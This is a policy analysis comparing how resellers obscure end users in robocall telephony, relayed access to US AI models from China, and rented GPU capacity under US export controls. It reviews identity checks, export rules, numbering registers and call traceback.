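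These three measures look for patterns of use, so they don't depend on knowing a customer's name, which in this market is often false or belongs to someone else. They can also flag large businesses by mistake, because those businesses can produce some of the same signals. If the provider responds by making answers slightly worse instead of closing the account, a customer flagged by mistake may never know to complain. On a shared account, everyone gets the worse answers, including a student who only wants help with an essay.

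### Identity checks, ownership rules and bans

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in trying to keep out users in China. Registration requires a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. On 5 September 2025 it also barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country, wherever that organisation operates. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting access through foreign subsidiaries. It works best on a company that signs up under its own name, since a relay doesn't tell Anthropic who owns its customers.

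In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie, but only for certain uses or when something about an account looks wrong. According to Qian, account sellers have responded with forgeries and by paying people in poorer countries to pass the check for them. The second method is a particular problem for a KYC rule because the document is real and the face matches it, but the person in the photograph has never sent a prompt. A check at registration can establish who opened an account but not who uses it afterwards, which the relay controls.

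Anthropic also bans accounts that it believes people in China control. Chinese users often complain that it suspended their accounts without warning, even though they had used a foreign phone number and payment card. A ban probably hurts an individual more than a relay, which has other accounts and can get replacements within hours. WIRED reports that the bans and users' efforts to evade them have helped the underground trade in access grow. Some of the people Anthropic bans may therefore become customers of the relays, where it knows even less about them.

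Rules also differ between suppliers of the same model. OpenAI blocked API use from China, but *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (Qian, 2025) explains that users there could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells them. Users can therefore get around a developer's restriction if any of its authorised resellers is less strict.

Little public evidence shows whether the checks work. Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses identity verification and other detection systems, and that it has worked to disrupt the networks that supply China. Anthropic reported finding 24,000 accounts in February but did not estimate how many it had missed. Relays were still offering discounts of 70–90% in May, a month after the selfie checks began, and Team Cymru found thousands of relays in September. The checks did not end the trade, though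 it might have been larger without them.

Relay prices would be a better test of each new restriction than the number of banned accounts, if they were recorded regularly before and after it. If identity checks make accounts scarce, relays should have to charge more. This test would still be imperfect, because a relay can absorb the higher cost by profiting from its customers' data or quietly switching customers to a cheaper model.

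## Rented GPU capacity and the rules on who uses it

A relay sells answers from a model that someone else trained. A company that wants to train its own model needs GPUs, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. For the next four years, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country without breaking American law. On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require licences for chips used in large rentals of this kind.

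Until then, a GPU tenant had much less reason to lie about its identity than a relay's customer did. When a data-centre operator didn't know who was using its machines, it was often because a broker had no reason to tell the operator.

### How a company that can't buy chips can rent them

Buying and renting fell under different rules because of how the US government interpreted the word "export". Since November 2023, anyone supplying advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final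 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore log in to a server owned by a Malaysian firm without anyone needing a licence, even though a seller would have needed one to supply the subsidiary with an identical server.

The Wall Street Journal described one such chain in November 2025. Aivres, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telephone company Indosat for about $100 million. The racks held about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Indosat rented the capacity to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. This chain matches the GPU example, except that it has no broker. The rules at the time did not require a licence for the rental as long as the work was not for military or intelligence purposes.

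US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix are among the seven. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that BIS cited the risk that unauthorised users would get advanced equipment. Being listed for that risk doesn't establish that any chips reached China.

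The next day Malaysia advised its data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). An operator can easily follow that advice when a listed company signs the contract itself. If a broker signs, the operator has to know whom the broker represents. A new subsidiary would not be on the list. Cox and Jones, the men behind the car-warranty calls, similarly used a series of company names.

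A company that buys chips to rent out could help a barred customer by shipping the chips to China or by letting the customer use them remotely. A seller can check for smuggling by inspecting the data centre and counting the machines, but this would not detect remote rental because the chips would still be there.

### What a compute provider can see

The more of the system a compute provider runs, the more it can observe. In the simplest arrangement, called colocation, tenants bring their own servers and the provider supplies space, electricity and cooling. The provider can measure how much power each tenant uses. If it also supplies the internet connection, it can see how much data goes in and out and which network addresses are at the other end.

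A provider that rents out bare machines knows the number and type of chips in them, and can often read the chips' temperature and power draw through a separate management system. A provider that runs the job-scheduling software also has a record of which account started each job, how many chips the job used and how long it ran.

A provider can use these measurements to guess what kind of work a tenant is doing. Training a large model typically keeps hundreds of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between the machines and comparatively little to the outside. A tenant answering users' requests has many small outside connections and a load that tends to rise and fall with the time of day. The guess can be wrong because a large scientific simulation may also keep many chips busy together for weeks.

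The provider normally can't tell which model the tenant is training, on what data or for what purpose. Tenants encrypt their files and connections, and some recent chips can keep data encrypted while processing it, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Without that protection, someone who controls the hardware might be able to copy the contents of its memory, but contracts usually forbid this, and few customers would stay with a provider that did it.

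None of these measurements shows who owns the tenant. The network addresses might lead to an office in Shanghai, or equally to a rented server in Singapore that passes the connection on. Evidence of ownership is in company registers, contracts and bank records. The operator in GPU knows exactly how much capacity it has rented out but very little about the work done on it, whereas the model developer in Prompt can read every request.

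The American rules have been based variously on quantity, ownership and purpose. An operator can apply a rule based on quantity fairly easily. A rule based on ownership requires documents, and for one based on purpose the operator mostly has to believe what the tenant tells it.

### American rules before November 2026

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, much as banks do with new customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

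Under the proposal, an American provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme, and would have had to stop dealing with any reseller that failed to. The checks would have covered at least the reseller and the reseller's customers. The provider would have held a description of the reseller's procedures, but not necessarily the customers' names. The proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian operator renting out its own machines would have had no duty under it.

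Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and by mid-2025 the department had neither finalised nor withdrawn it. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that the duty to report AI training was based on, but the customer checks were also based on an older order from January 2021. The November 2026 rule amends different regulations, so it does not put the proposal into effect.

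In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. Most countries would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a government could have doubled its country's allowance by committing to protect the chips.

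Buyers in the United States and 18 allies and partners would have had easier access to the chips. For certain shipments, the buyer would have had to promise not to transfer the chips outside that group or rent them over the internet to anyone outside it, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have received the promise before any chips shipped. The seller would have checked the buyer's promise but would not have had to identify who rented the chips from the buyer.

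The AI Diffusion Rule also gave cloud providers a new "red flag", a warning sign that calls for further questions before a company goes ahead. It applied when a provider helped certain foreign-owned companies train a model that the rule controlled. A provider renting out bare machines might not have known that its tenant was training a model, let alone one powerful enough for the rule to control. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

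A narrower requirement followed in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China, but it now agreed to consider applications for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must describe the KYC procedures that the chips' recipient uses to keep out unauthorised remote users, meaning blacklisted parties and military, intelligence or weapons users. The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located in China, Macau or six other countries, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.

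These conditions extend to the customers of the company that receives the chips. An ordinary Chinese business may appear on the list and still be an acceptable user. But the exporter submits the list with its application, so a tenant who arrives a year later won't be on it. If the recipient rents to a broker, the exporter also depends on that broker to say who its customers are. The conditions apply only to chips going to China or Macau, so they don't cover a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

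On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that whether the 2023 licence requirement covers a foreign subsidiary depends on its ultimate parent, so a seller must establish who owns a buyer in Kuala Lumpur before shipping advanced chips there. The guidance added no new duty. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire advanced chips. The guidance concerned chip sales, so a seller that had checked an independent operator's ownership did not have to identify the operator's tenants.

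Congress has considered dealing with rentals directly. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to control remote access to restricted technology, as it already controls physical exports. Whether companies had to identify their customers would depend on the rules the department wrote under it. The bill needs the Senate's approval to become law.

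### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated rentals without waiting for that authority. Its new rule controls what happens to the chips, so it does not have to treat every rental as an export. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre serving certain foreign companies on a large scale. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits on chip sales.

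The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If an operator begins serving a covered company on a large scale, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they weren't involved in the original sale. American law can apply to a Malaysian operator because the chips stay subject to US export rules wherever they are. Those rules normally exempt foreign-made products with little American content, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this exemption doesn't apply here.

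The licence requirement begins above 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s by Nvidia's published speeds. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would have been roughly seven times the threshold. TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer keeps them, so renting 1,000 H100s for a week counts the same as renting them for a year.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a unit. Otherwise, an operator could stay below it by dividing a large rental among several buildings. A tenant might still rent 600 H100s from each of two unconnected operators and stay below the limit at both, and neither operator would necessarily know about the other rental. But training one model on both sets of chips would be slower and more difficult, because the machines have to exchange data constantly. Splitting a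 rental would therefore hinder the tenant more than spreading calls over a million numbers hindered Sumco Panama.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. This exemption depends on purpose, while the rest of the rule is based on quantity and ownership. An operator that rents out bare machines may have little evidence beyond the tenant's word that 2,000 chips are running a recommender system and not training a language model.

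The rule applies to "direct or indirect access", so it still covers a rental when a broker sits between the operator and a Chinese company. In principle, the licence requirement applies through any number of intermediaries, but in practice it depends on what the operator knows. Export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An operator that rents 800 chips to a two-person brokerage and never asks who will use them would be taking a considerable risk.

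The duty to investigate is less clear when the customer is a broker. BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If local investors own the broker, a check of its shareholders will find no Chinese owner, even if every tenant it brings is Chinese. A data centre operator could read the duty as covering only the company that signs the contract, but a regulator could argue that an adequate check of a broker must include its customers. The 2024 proposal would have avoided this argument by requiring resellers to run their own checks.

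The November rule amends the record-keeping part of the export regulations, which has long required companies to keep documents about controlled transactions for five years. An operator would keep documents such as contracts, licences and ownership checks to show that a transfer was lawful, but these would not necessarily show which company was logged in on a particular day. To find that out, an investigator would need the operator's access logs and the broker's customer records, which may be in different countries.

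The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. According to Stan, companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. For other buyers, BIS can use the licence application to ask about tenants before the chips leave.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator planning to buy the next generation of chips but weaker for one that already has all it needs. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or clarify the position of brokers.

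### Where each rule stops in GPU

How these rules affect the GPU example depends on where the companies are based and who owns them. Suppose the data centre is in Malaysia and has Malaysian owners, the broker is a Singapore firm with Singaporean owners, and the renting company is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent.

| Measure | Status | Duty in GPU | Last party checked |
|---|---|---|---|
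| January 2024 proposal | No final rule by mid-2025 | None, because the operator is not American | Nobody; with an American operator, the renting company |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | The hardware seller would have needed a licence within Malaysia's allowance | The operator |
| January 2026 licence conditions | Adopted 15 January 2026 | None, because the chips are not going to China or Macau | Nobody; for chips going there, the recipient's listed remote users |
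| May 2026 guidance | In force; confirms a 2023 requirement | The hardware seller checks who owns the operator | The operator |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; needs Senate approval | None until the Commerce Department writes rules under it | Nobody |
| November 2026 rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | The seller and operator check their customers; they need a licence if they know of covered use above the threshold | The broker for certain; the renting company if the operator asks or already knows |

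Only the November rule gives the operator in this version of the GPU case a reason to look past the broker, and the type of chip decides whether the rule's licence requirement applies. If the company rents 500 H100s, the total is about 7.9 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence to serve it, assuming it has no other covered customers. If the same company rents 500 B200s through the same broker, the total is 18 million TPP, well over the limit.

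Above the threshold, the renting company now has a reason to hide its ownership. It could ask the broker to describe it, accurately, as a Singapore software firm and leave out its parent. Or it could find a front company with no Chinese owners to sign the contract, much as account sellers pay strangers to pass Anthropic's selfie check. An ownership check would then correctly identify the front company's owners but not the company using the GPUs.

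The operator has more ways to detect a front company than a carrier or a model developer would. It can refuse to hand over the machines until the broker names the tenant and its parent. It can ban further resale in the contract and require payment from the named tenant's own bank account. Once the work begins, it can check whether logins come from where the tenant says its offices are. A careful front company could prepare for all of these checks, but it would have to keep up the pretence for two months, and the operator could switch the machines off at any point.

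## Who counts as the end user, and who keeps the record

Whether an operator that has checked a front company's papers has identified "the user" depends on what its record is supposed to contain.

A record about a resale chain could name the next buyer, meaning the direct customer of the company that keeps the record, or the last seller, which serves the end user. It could also name the account holder, meaning the person or organisation whose name is on the account that carries the traffic, or whoever controls how that account is used. The difference between holding and controlling an account is easy to overlook because an honest telephone subscriber does both.

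| What a record might name | Call | Prompt | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next buyer | The VoIP reseller, which buys from Carrier 1 | The stranger who registered the account | The broker |
| Company that serves the end user | The VoIP reseller | The relay | The broker |
| Account holder | The company name that the fraudster made up | The stranger | The renting company, or a front company that signs for it |
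| Whoever controls the account | The fraudster | The relay, which lets its customers use it | The renting company |

In Call and GPU, the next buyer also serves the end user, but only because each chain has a single reseller. If there were a second reseller in the chain, Carrier 1 might never have heard of the reseller that signed up the fraudster.

American telephone registers are mostly meant to identify the company that serves the end user. That company has the customer's name, address and payment details, or at least what the customer claimed they were, and an investigator can subpoena them. A register that shows where to send the subpoena doesn't need to hold the details of millions of subscribers. Three registers hold information about resellers, though regulators and the industry built them mainly to manage the supply of numbers, route calls and collect a subsidy.

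### "Assigned" and "intermediate" numbers

Companies that hold US telephone numbers must report on their use by 1 February and 1 August each year. These Numbering Resource Utilization/Forecast (NRUF) reports are mainly used to predict when an area code will run out of numbers. Two of their categories matter for resale. A number is "assigned" if it is in service for a particular customer or has an order pending. It is "intermediate" if the holder has passed it to another company for that company's own customers.

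The holder of an intermediate number is supposed to give the name and contact details of the company that received it. The recipient is then supposed to report the same number and name the company it came from. If everyone complied, an investigator could start with the provider of record and follow the names to the company that serves the end user.

In practice, the names are often missing. The North American Numbering Council advised the FCC on the problem in its December 2024 *Report on Direct Access to Numbers by Interconnected Voice over Internet Protocol*. The report describes one state where nearly all providers listed their customers' numbers as assigned. The few that used the intermediate category rarely filled in the field for the reseller's name. The national association of state utility regulators told the FCC that companies receiving intermediate numbers often don't file at all,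 and that some of those that do file won't say who supplied the numbers, citing privacy and legal concerns. These are regulators' observations rather than a national count, so they show that the problem is common but not how large it is.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. A reseller may take a block of 1,000 numbers as stock, or it may request one number at a time for a customer who is already waiting. ATIS's *Comments of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions* (2026), a filing by the body that writes the industry's numbering guidelines, argues that a number requested for a waiting customer is properly "assigned". Industry instructions classify it the same way and don't require the reseller to report it, so a wholesaler can follow them and never name the reseller. According to NANC's *Final Report and Recommendations of the North American Numbering Council*, providers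 that don't know who their customers' customers are may also automatically list resold numbers as assigned, and this becomes more likely with each layer of resale.

Enforcement has been weak. The numbering administrator can refuse new numbers to a company that fails to file, but that threat has little effect on a reseller that gets all its numbers from wholesalers. The FCC can also audit number holders, but NANC noted in January 2023 that the FCC had not done so for more than 15 years.

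In March 2026 the FCC proposed to split the intermediate category into three. Suppose a wholesaler has given a reseller 1,000 numbers. The reseller's customers use 600, another reseller has 100 and 300 are idle. The wholesaler would report 600 as "intermediate assigned" and 100 as "intermediate other", and the regulator could work out the idle 300 by subtraction. The wholesaler would have to collect these figures from the reseller and report the reseller's name, contact details and the ID number it uses to file revenue reports. The FCC reasons that a wholesaler that can't or won't do this may not know its resellers well enough.

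Industry groups mostly opposed the split. ATIS called it confusing and said that numbers change hands too often for wholesalers to collect the figures easily, though it accepted that the form could have entries to identify resellers. In its *Reply Comments to FCC NPRM re Robocalling Numbering Policies* (2026), ATIS claimed significant support for its position among other commenters. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet telephone companies, opposed new restrictions on resale but agreed with the FCC that the current reports don't give enough visibility into it (VON, 2026).

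Commenters disagree mainly about what better reports would achieve. INCOMPAS's *Comments Combatting Illegal Robocalls Through FCC Numbering Policies* (2026), filed by a trade group for competitive telecom companies, argues that companies can't file often enough to keep up with illegal callers. NASUCA's *Reply Comments of Consumer Groups re Numbering Policies* (2026), from an association of state consumer advocates and its allies, supports expanded reports because they would speed up investigations.

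The Sumco Panama case supports both arguments. The group bought its numbers in November and December 2020 and was calling by January, but the sellers' reports covering those purchases were not due until 1 February 2021. Numbers bought in January would not have appeared in a report until August. Reports could not have prevented the calls, but a complete one might have spared the FCC some of its work with chat logs and bank statements. It would probably have named Geist Telecom, which received the numbers, but the FCC would still have had to find the companies that dialled.

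A report every six months also misses numbers that change hands between reports. NANC describes businesses that take 100 numbers, use them until fewer people answer, release them and take another 100. An investigator needs to know who had a number on the day of a call. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls, was planning to test a "number trace" for this purpose in late 2024. The group would ask the provider of record who received the number, then ask that company the same question, and continue until it reached the caller's supplier or someone refused to answer.

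On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). VoIP providers with direct access will also have to make new national security certifications (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). But companies can also get numbers from wholesalers. To find out whether a barred company was doing so, the FCC would need the reseller names that these reports often lack.

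### The reseller's name in the porting database

People who change phone companies can usually keep, or "port", their number. A central database records which company's network now serves each ported number, and police use it to find out which company to ask about a caller. When the service came from a reseller, the database originally showed only the company whose network the reseller used.

*NANC 399* (2005), a proposal by NeuStar, the company that ran the database, reported that the network company often had no information about the subscriber and frequently could not easily identify the reseller either. NeuStar proposed adding a field, Alternative SPID (AltSPID), for a four-character code identifying the reseller. To avoid disrupting existing systems, it made the field optional and turned it off by default.

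In a May 2008 letter in NANC's records, Steven Lowenstein of the US Marshals Service, the federal agency that hunts fugitives, asked NeuStar to add the missing name field to LEAP, its lookup service for police. He wrote that in nearly every investigation involving a reseller, the Marshals wasted time on subpoenas, court orders or search warrants served "on the wrong company". They learned of the mistake only when that company replied that the person wasn't its customer. He added that in life-or-death emergencies, the delay put people in danger.

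An official in a New York district attorney's office wrote that the field could save its investigators hours of research. A police sergeant in Maryland said police ultimately wanted the same search to return the subscriber's details too, though he admitted this was "a tall order". The letters are not a neutral sample, because NeuStar was collecting them to persuade the carriers to support the change, and none of them includes a count of misdirected orders. Still, the Marshals had little reason to invent the problem, and it matches what NeuStar had described three years earlier.

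The field is still optional, but in March 2026 the FCC proposed making it mandatory for ported numbers that a reseller serves. One of its reasons, unrelated to crime, is that customers may be unable to move their numbers to another provider when a VoIP reseller stops paying its wholesaler and collapses. The FCC wants to know which company can help those customers.

A mandatory field could still hold bad data. In *What the FCC Is Proposing for Numbering*, iconectiv, the database's current operator, supports the goal but points out that resellers have no standard code. Two wholesalers can create different codes for the same reseller, so a search for one code would miss the numbers under the other. The field already holds information about relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities. And iconectiv can't tell which numbers are resold, so it can't know whether an empty field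 means there is no reseller or a wholesaler left one out. It wants the companies that create the records to be responsible for them.

Even with good data, the proposal would leave out many of the numbers that robocallers use, because it does not cover numbers that come straight from a wholesaler's stock and have never moved between phone companies at a customer's request. Extending the requirement to them could greatly increase the volume of records, and iconectiv warns that carriers' systems are already short of capacity.

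### Proof of resale for the Universal Service Fund

A wholesaler loses little by leaving a reseller's name off a number report, but a missing record is expensive under the rules of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries.

Phone companies pay into the fund based on their revenue from end users for interstate and international service. If wholesalers also paid on their sales to resellers, companies would pay twice on the same service. A wholesaler can therefore exclude those sales, but only if the buyer meets the fund's definition of a reseller. The buyer must include the service in its own telecom products. It must also pay into the fund itself, or have reason to expect that a company further along the chain will, according to *2026 499A Series EFile Basics and New Features* from the Universal Service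 Administrative Company (USAC), which collects the money.

The usual proof is a certificate that the reseller signs every year. The wholesaler also keeps the reseller's legal name, address, contact person, phone number and USAC ID number. According to the FCC, a wholesaler without this file can offer "other reliable proof", which USAC judges case by case. USAC checks certificates at random. USAC's *Contributor Office Hours* (2025) warns that if a reseller has no valid certificate, the wholesaler must report the sale as an end-user sale and may owe more to the fund.

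Suppose Carrier 1 sells the reseller $200,000 of interstate service in a year, and the reseller charges its own customers $300,000. USAC's *Revenue Reporting for VoIP Resellers* (2026) exempts companies that would owe less than $10,000 a year and sets the 2026 cut-off at $37,175 of revenue, which implies a rate of about 27%.

| | Carrier 1 holds valid proof | Carrier 1 has no proof and USAC checks |
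|---|---|---|
| Carrier 1 owes on its $200,000 sale | $0 | $54,000 |
| Carrier 1's profit on the sale, at 10% before the charge | $20,000 | A loss of $34,000 |
| Reseller owes on its $300,000 of sales | $81,000 | $81,000 |

If USAC checks one reseller in 20, a missing certificate has an expected cost of $2,700. If getting the certificate costs Carrier 1 $100 of staff time, getting it would save money on average as long as the chance of a check was higher than one in 540.

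The wholesaler can also pass the cost on to the reseller, which gives the reseller a reason to cooperate. Verizon's *Federal Universal Service Fund (FUSF) Surcharge Exemption* gave resellers until 28 February 2026 to renew their certificates. If a reseller misses the deadline, Verizon removes its exemption and adds the surcharge to its bill.

This arrangement works because an honest reseller saves money by identifying itself. Buyers don't have to prove that they are end users, since the wholesaler pays the full charge on any buyer that doesn't claim to be a reseller. The fund also counts some resellers as end users. A reseller with $30,000 of sales, for example, is below the cut-off for contributing directly, so its wholesaler reports the sale as end-user revenue, even if the reseller has a hundred customers of its own.

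The certificate names the next buyer, which may sell to another reseller, but it doesn't have to name the company that finally serves the end user. It also doesn't show whether the buyer's customers are honest, so the reseller in Call could sign one truthfully while carrying the fraudster's calls. The certificate is still evidence against the argument that wholesalers can't keep basic information about their buyers, and the FCC mentions it in its proposal to put reseller names in the number reports. The FCC sees no need to overhaul the certificate itself, and its *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Proposed Changes* (2026) lists no change to it for 2027.

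### Customer lists and section 222(b)

A reseller often competes with its own wholesaler. Suppose the reseller in Call also provides phones to 40 law firms. If it gave Carrier 1 their names and monthly bills, Carrier 1's sales staff could offer each firm the same service for 10% less and take the reseller's business. For this reason, ATIS objects to rules that would make competitors exchange proprietary information. It also says wholesalers should not have to manage their competitors' compliance.

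Section 222(b) of the Communications Act, the main US telecom law, gives carriers some protection when they share proprietary information with each other. A carrier that receives such information in order to provide a telecom service may use it only for that purpose, and not for its own marketing. When Verizon customers switched to a cable company and kept their phone numbers, Verizon learned from the requests to move the numbers that they were leaving, and offered them discounts and gift cards to stay. The FCC enforced the rule in 2008 by ordering Verizon to stop, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2009.

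If Carrier 1 needs the law firms' names to set up their lines, section 222(b) lets its technicians use the names but bars its sales staff from using them. The reseller would still have to notice a breach and prove it, which could be hard because three firms that left for Carrier 1 might have done so after seeing an advertisement. The section also fits poorly with names that a wholesaler collects to satisfy a regulator, because it covers information that a carrier receives to provide service. And it protects information from another carrier. A small VoIP reseller may not legally be a carrier, in which case it would have to rely on its contract.

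Section 222(b) limits how a wholesaler uses the names, but it does not stop the wholesaler from keeping them or an investigator from subpoenaing them. Regulators can also avoid much of the conflict by having each reseller report directly to a neutral administrator. The FCC has asked whether all resellers should file their own number reports, which would let it compare their figures with the wholesalers'. ATIS would accept this for resellers that run their own equipment, because their outgoing calls may never pass through the wholesaler's network. For resellers without their own equipment, it argues that the wholesaler carries the calls and can deal with abuse itself.

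### The registers in Prompt and GPU

These registers would work fairly well for AI companies that resell openly. A developer could list OpenRouter's account as intermediate, and an investigator tracing a suspicious request would know to send the subpoena to OpenRouter. OpenRouter might have little more than a cryptocurrency wallet to identify the customer, as the reseller in Call had only a false company name. Section 222(b) would not protect OpenRouter's customer list, because it applies to telecom carriers. If a developer demanded the list and then approached the customers itself, OpenRouter would have to rely on its contract and general law.

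The relay in Prompt would not appear in any of them. The developer would list the account as assigned to the stranger who registered it, and believe this was correct. A field for the reseller's name would stay empty because the developer, like iconectiv, can't see which accounts someone has resold. A subpoena would go first to the developer and then to the stranger, who might know only who bought the account.

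A certificate like the Universal Service Fund's would fail for a different reason. A telephone reseller has an incentive to certify that it is a reseller, because it pays more if it looks like an end user. A relay that looks like an end user pays less, since it can share out a cheap personal subscription, so it would never volunteer a certificate. The fund's rules also don't require anyone to prove that they are not reselling. A developer could create a similar incentive by charging the full API price for heavy use unless the customer verified who was using the account. That would remove the relay's discount but also raise the bill for an honest programmer who works long hours.

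The GPU case is easier because the broker has no reason to hide that it is a broker. The operator could list the chips as intermediate and name the broker, which would list them as assigned to the renting company. But reporting every six months would be too infrequent. If the two-month rental ran from March to April, the chips might be idle or rented to someone else by the end of June, and the company would not appear in the report. The operator would need to record each rental when it began.

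A regulator could also give the operator a financial reason to ask for names. The 2024 cloud identification proposal would have cut off resellers that didn't check their customers. A rule modelled on the Universal Service Fund could instead treat a broker as a covered Chinese customer until it certified who its tenants were and who owned them. An operator renting 800 H100s to a broker would then need an export licence unless it had the broker's certificate, because 800 H100s exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. The certificate would have to cover each rental, because a broker's tenants change far more often than a phone company's status as a reseller.

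If a front company signed for the chips, the broker could accurately certify the company's name and owners, and a subpoena would reach the right broker. The broker's file would identify the account holder, but the investigator would still need login records and bank statements to find out who controlled the machines.

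## Tracing a call back one carrier at a time

An investigator can trace a call without a register by asking each carrier in turn which company handed it the call. Each carrier knows this because it bills that company, so traceback works even if no company knows the whole chain. A register, by contrast, helps only if someone has already entered the right name in it.

The records already exist, and nobody has to gather them in one place. But the investigator depends on every company along the route still having its record of the call and being willing to look it up.

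### From the victim's phone to the caller

Suppose the victim in Call reports a call that came at 2:14 p.m. Carrier 4 searches its call detail records, the entries carriers keep for billing, for a call to the victim at that time from the number on the display. The matching entry shows that the call arrived from Carrier 3. Carrier 3 runs the same search and identifies Carrier 2, which identifies Carrier 1, which identifies the VoIP reseller. The reseller is the first to find a customer's account instead of another company. It can hand over the false company name, the payment details and the internet address the fraudster used.

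Tracing uses the displayed number only as a search term, so it doesn't matter whether the caller had any right to it. But if any carrier altered the number, which the 2011 rule against phantom traffic forbids, the next search would probably fail.

*Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024) reports that before 2019, tracing a single call could take several subpoenas and months of work. In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, a law against robocalls that required the FCC to put one body in charge of tracing. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), led by the trade association USTelecom, has filled that role since July 2020. The ITG picks suspicious calls from consumer reports, police referrals and honeypots, which are phone lines set up to attract unwanted calls. It then contacts the carriers one after another through an online portal, where police and regulators can look up the results.

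Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025) reports that the ITG had no competitor when the FCC invited applications for the role in 2025. According to the trade news site Commsrisk, there is an inherent conflict of interest in how the group is funded.

### The 24-hour rule

In December 2020 the FCC began requiring carriers to answer trace requests "fully and in a timely manner". The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023) replaced this with a 24-hour limit for every voice provider in the call chain. The limit had previously applied only to gateway providers, the companies that bring foreign calls into the United States. It covers requests from the FCC, law enforcement and the ITG.

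The FCC wanted quick answers because carriers keep call records for different lengths of time. A company that wants to protect a caller can wait until its records are gone. INCOMPAS asked for 48 hours, or for the right to reply that an answer would take longer. The FCC refused, partly because a dishonest company could stall with such a reply, but it allows waivers for unexpected problems.

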